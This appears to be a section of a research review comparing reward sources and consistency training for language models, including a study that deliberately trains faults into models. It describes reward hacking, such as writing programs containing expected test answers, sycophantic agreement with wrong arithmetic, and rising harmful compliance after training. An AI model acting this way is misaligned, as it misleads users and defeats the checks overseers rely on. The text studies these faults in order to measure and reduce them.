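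Developers usually train models on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards and on chat prompts with reward models. If the two models differ, either the prompts or the reward could be responsible. Yin and colleagues therefore varied the prompts and the reward separately. Each run started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used 5,000 prompts and the same training procedure. The prompts were mathematics problems, chat prompts, or questions from the web on many subjects, mostly science and engineering. Chat prompts could not be paired with a verifier because they have no reference answers.

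They measured open-ended performance with AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. In both, a judge compares the model's responses with those of a fixed reference model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins. The AlpacaEval score is adjusted so that responses don't win just by being longer.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
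| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9, so training on problems with checkable answers improved responses to open-ended requests. Chat training with a reward model raised it to 61.2, more than twice the gain. The mathematics score was almost the same (79.2 compared with 79.8), so the difference between the two models would not have been visible from mathematics scores alone.

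Changing the prompts raised AlpacaEval scores more than changing the reward. On mathematics prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model added only 4.4 points, probably because solutions to a mathematics problem differ little in quality apart from correctness. On web questions, the same change added 12.7 points. Keeping the reward model and replacing mathematics prompts with chat prompts added 26.9 points.

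Training on more checkable problems did not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval. The order of training also mattered. When Yin and colleagues trained the chat-trained model further on mathematics with a verifier, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, although its mathematics score rose slightly.

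The ranking was the same in several checks. An eight-billion-parameter model scored 35.6 on AlpacaEval after mathematics training with a verifier and 63.6 after chat training. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores in the same order, 8.9 after mathematics training and 21.9 after chat training. The exact size of the gain means little because it depends so heavily on the judge.

The study is useful but indirect evidence about consistency methods, because it tested reasoning training and none of its rewards compared a model's answers to related questions. Its open-ended scores measure preference, not correctness. This gave the chat-trained model an advantage, since it was trained to produce responses that a model of human preferences scored highly, and the test used another model to judge which response was better. Part of the rise from the low starting score to 29.9 probably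 came from learning to give a complete answer, because a model that has only been pre-trained often doesn't answer requests properly.

### Rewarding answers for agreeing

A reward can also come from agreement among a model's own answers, which needs neither an answer key nor human preferences. This is much closer to a consistency method. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, adapted majority voting in this way for tasks whose answers never match word for word. The model writes 64 responses to a prompt. The software uses an embedding model to group similar responses and discards all but the largest group, $C$. It then scores each remaining response $a_j$ by its average similarity to the others:

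$$S(a_j) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{k \neq j} \mathrm{sim}(a_j, a_k)$$

Suppose the group contains three responses, A, B and C. If the similarity is 0.9 between A and B, 0.8 between A and C, and 0.6 between B and C, the scores are 0.57 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.47 for C. Training then makes A more likely relative to C. The model learns from such pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which developers normally use with human preferences.

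Jiang and colleagues tested semantic voting on six models with one to eight billion parameters, which translated text into English and summarized news and medical articles. The method improved nearly every score, though often only slightly. Llama-8B, initially the best translator of the six, gained at most 0.6 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of word overlap with a reference translation.

A control experiment shows that the agreement scores were informative. Some models improve even when the reward is meaningless, perhaps because training brings out abilities they already have. To check for this, the researchers reversed every pair, so that training favoured the least typical response. The models did worse than when trained on the correct pairs, and in nearly all cases worse than with no training.

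These tasks are open-ended only in a limited sense. A translation has many acceptable versions, but the source text determines their meaning, so a response unlike all the others probably contains a mistake. An unusual report, however, may include something important that the others missed. If six reports on a footbridge give floods as the cause and a seventh identifies a crack, semantic voting would train the model not to write the seventh. The score might also fail to detect a report that names the wrong pier, since embedding models can miss a changed fact.

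An experiment with more varied requests gave a worse result. In *SARL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with EMPO on Qwen3-4B. EMPO groups a model's responses by meaning and rewards each one according to the size of its group. If five of eight responses blame floods and three blame the welds, the five get a higher reward. They trained the model separately on mathematics and on open-ended requests such as planning, advice and creative writing. Their open-ended test was WildBench, in which a language model judges responses to requests from real users.

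| Reward used in training | Mathematics, average of four tests | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 64.5 | 29.9 |
| Match with the answer key | 71.7 | – |
| Match with the majority answer (TTRL) | 71.1 | – |
| Size of the response's group (EMPO) | 71.5 | 29.2 |
| Structure of the reasoning (SARL) | 72.2 | 39.0 |

In mathematics, EMPO, which rewards agreement, worked about as well as rewarding correct answers. On WildBench, the EMPO-trained model's score fell by 0.7 points, or 2.4%. It gained 1.3 points on mathematics requests but lost 3.0 on requests for information and advice and 1.8 on coding. Rewarding agreement therefore showed no overall benefit on WildBench, but the differences are small and come from one small model, so they don't show that it does harm.

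One possible reason is that the open-ended responses were too alike. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each response's reward with those of the other responses to the same prompt. If all eight responses are in one group, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Ahmed and Elafifi found that nearly all of a small model's answers to a typical open-ended prompt were in one group.

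SARL raised the WildBench score by 30.4% with the same algorithm, and by 34.6% with PPO, but it doesn't reward agreement. It looks at the reasoning a model writes before each answer. The software splits the reasoning into steps, groups steps with similar embeddings, and links two groups whenever a step from one directly follows a step from the other. The reward is

$$\frac{C}{2} + \frac{1}{1+L},$$

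where $C$ measures how often a group's neighbours are also linked to each other, and $L$ is the average number of links on the shortest path between two groups. Suppose a response plans, calculates and then checks. The three groups form a chain, so $C = 0$, $L = 4/3$ and the reward is 0.43. If it then goes back from checking to planning, the three groups form a triangle, $C$ and $L$ are both 1, and the reward rises to 1.

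This reward doesn't check whether the steps are true, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to exploit it. The WildBench gain also depends on an automated judge. Still, the result shows that Qwen3-4B had room to improve on these requests, so EMPO's failure to help must have another cause.

### When consistency training reinforces a fault

A model can be consistently wrong, and training it on its own answers may make this worse. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They made 108 flawed models by training faults into open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then applied consistency training and measured whether each fault became more or less common.

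They studied four faults:

- Reward hacking means exploiting loopholes to get a high score, for example by writing a program that contains the expected test answers.
- Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow training, such as training on risky financial advice, to unrelated subjects.
- Spurious correlations are misleading shortcuts, such as judging a restaurant review by whether it mentions the ambience.
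- Sycophancy was tested with arithmetic. A user asks, for example, whether the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, and a sycophantic model agrees, although the answer is 6.

In five of the seven methods, the model writes answers and then trains on them. It may keep the answer it is most confident in, keep the one another model ranks highest, keep an answer only if it matches the model's answer in another format, revise a first draft, or grade its own answer. The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one neutral and one with a misleading cue. Bias-augmented consistency training teaches the model to give the same output to the second prompt as to the first, and activation consistency training does the same for its internal activations. Only the format check and the two paired methods directly compare responses to related prompts, so the study covers more than consistency training in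 the narrow sense.

The table shows how the faults changed. The first column covers all seven methods. The others give the average percentage-point change in how often each fault occurred for models with up to 20 billion parameters.

| Fault | Runs in which it became less common | Five methods that train on the model's answers | Paired prompts, output | Paired prompts, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
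| Reward hacking | 63% of 175 | −9.1 | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% of 160 | −1.8 | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlations | 50% of 173 | −0.3 | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% of 174 | +4.2 | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but made sycophancy more common. Results varied widely between runs, so the average effect is a poor predictor of the effect on any one model.

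Africa and Mani also proved that generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score makes a fault more common if high-scoring answers are more likely to have it, and less common if they are less likely to have it. If the score is unrelated to the fault, selection changes nothing. For example, suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and that 60% of the high-scoring answers and 20% of the low-scoring ones are sycophantic. A single answer is then sycophantic 40% of the time. The better-scoring of two answers comes from the high-scoring half 75% of the time, so it is sycophantic in 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% of cases. With four answers, the figure is 57.5%.

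In the experiments, the share of faulty answers usually differed by less than 10 points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers, so selecting by score should have had little effect. Yet the faults changed a lot, and in a test on reward hacking, training on a single unselected answer worked about as well as training on the best of several. Africa and Mani conclude that most of the change came from training on the model's own answers, which shifts its behaviour regardless of how those answers are selected.

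A control supports this for two of the faults. When the model trained on one answer per prompt, with no scoring or selection, reward hacking fell in 70% of 20 runs and emergent misalignment in 80%. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points on average, while it rose by 4.2 points with the five methods. This suggests that selecting or revising answers amplifies sycophancy, but the evidence is weak because, in direct comparisons with the control, only the format check increased sycophancy significantly more (p = 0.042).

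A consistency check can remove a fault that appears in only some answer formats but miss one that appears in all of them. If a sycophantic model wrongly accepts 8 as the greatest common divisor whether it answers directly, step by step or in a structured format, the wrong answer passes the check and the model trains on it. If a model exploits a loophole in only one format, its answers disagree and the check may filter them out. Africa and Mani found that sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms. However, they compared answers from a small model and a large one, which gives only indirect evidence of how stable a fault is within one model.

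The effect of training also depends on the starting model. Earlier studies used the paired-prompt methods to reduce sycophancy in ordinary models, which usually gave sound answers to neutral prompts. The models in this study were already sycophantic on neutral prompts, so the same methods taught them to be sycophantic everywhere. The methods that train on a model's own answers raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the pre-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, but barely changed it in the instruction-tuned version.

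Model size may also change the outcome. Reward hacking usually fell in smaller models, but in ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models it never fell and rose by 23 points on average. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models exploit loopholes more coherently, which would make this behavior more stable. With so few runs, this is only a hypothesis, but it is a reason not to assume that results from small models apply to leading ones.

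Consistency training can also have side effects on behaviors other than the one researchers are studying. On StrongREJECT, which tests compliance with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after training, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. Tests of whether consistency gains carry over to open-ended tasks should therefore measure sycophancy and harmful compliance as well as correctness.

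When Africa and Mani had an outside reward model choose among answers from flawed models, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs. Yin and colleagues used the same reward model for chat training, so a large gain on AlpacaEval could come with a greater tendency to agree with users who are wrong.
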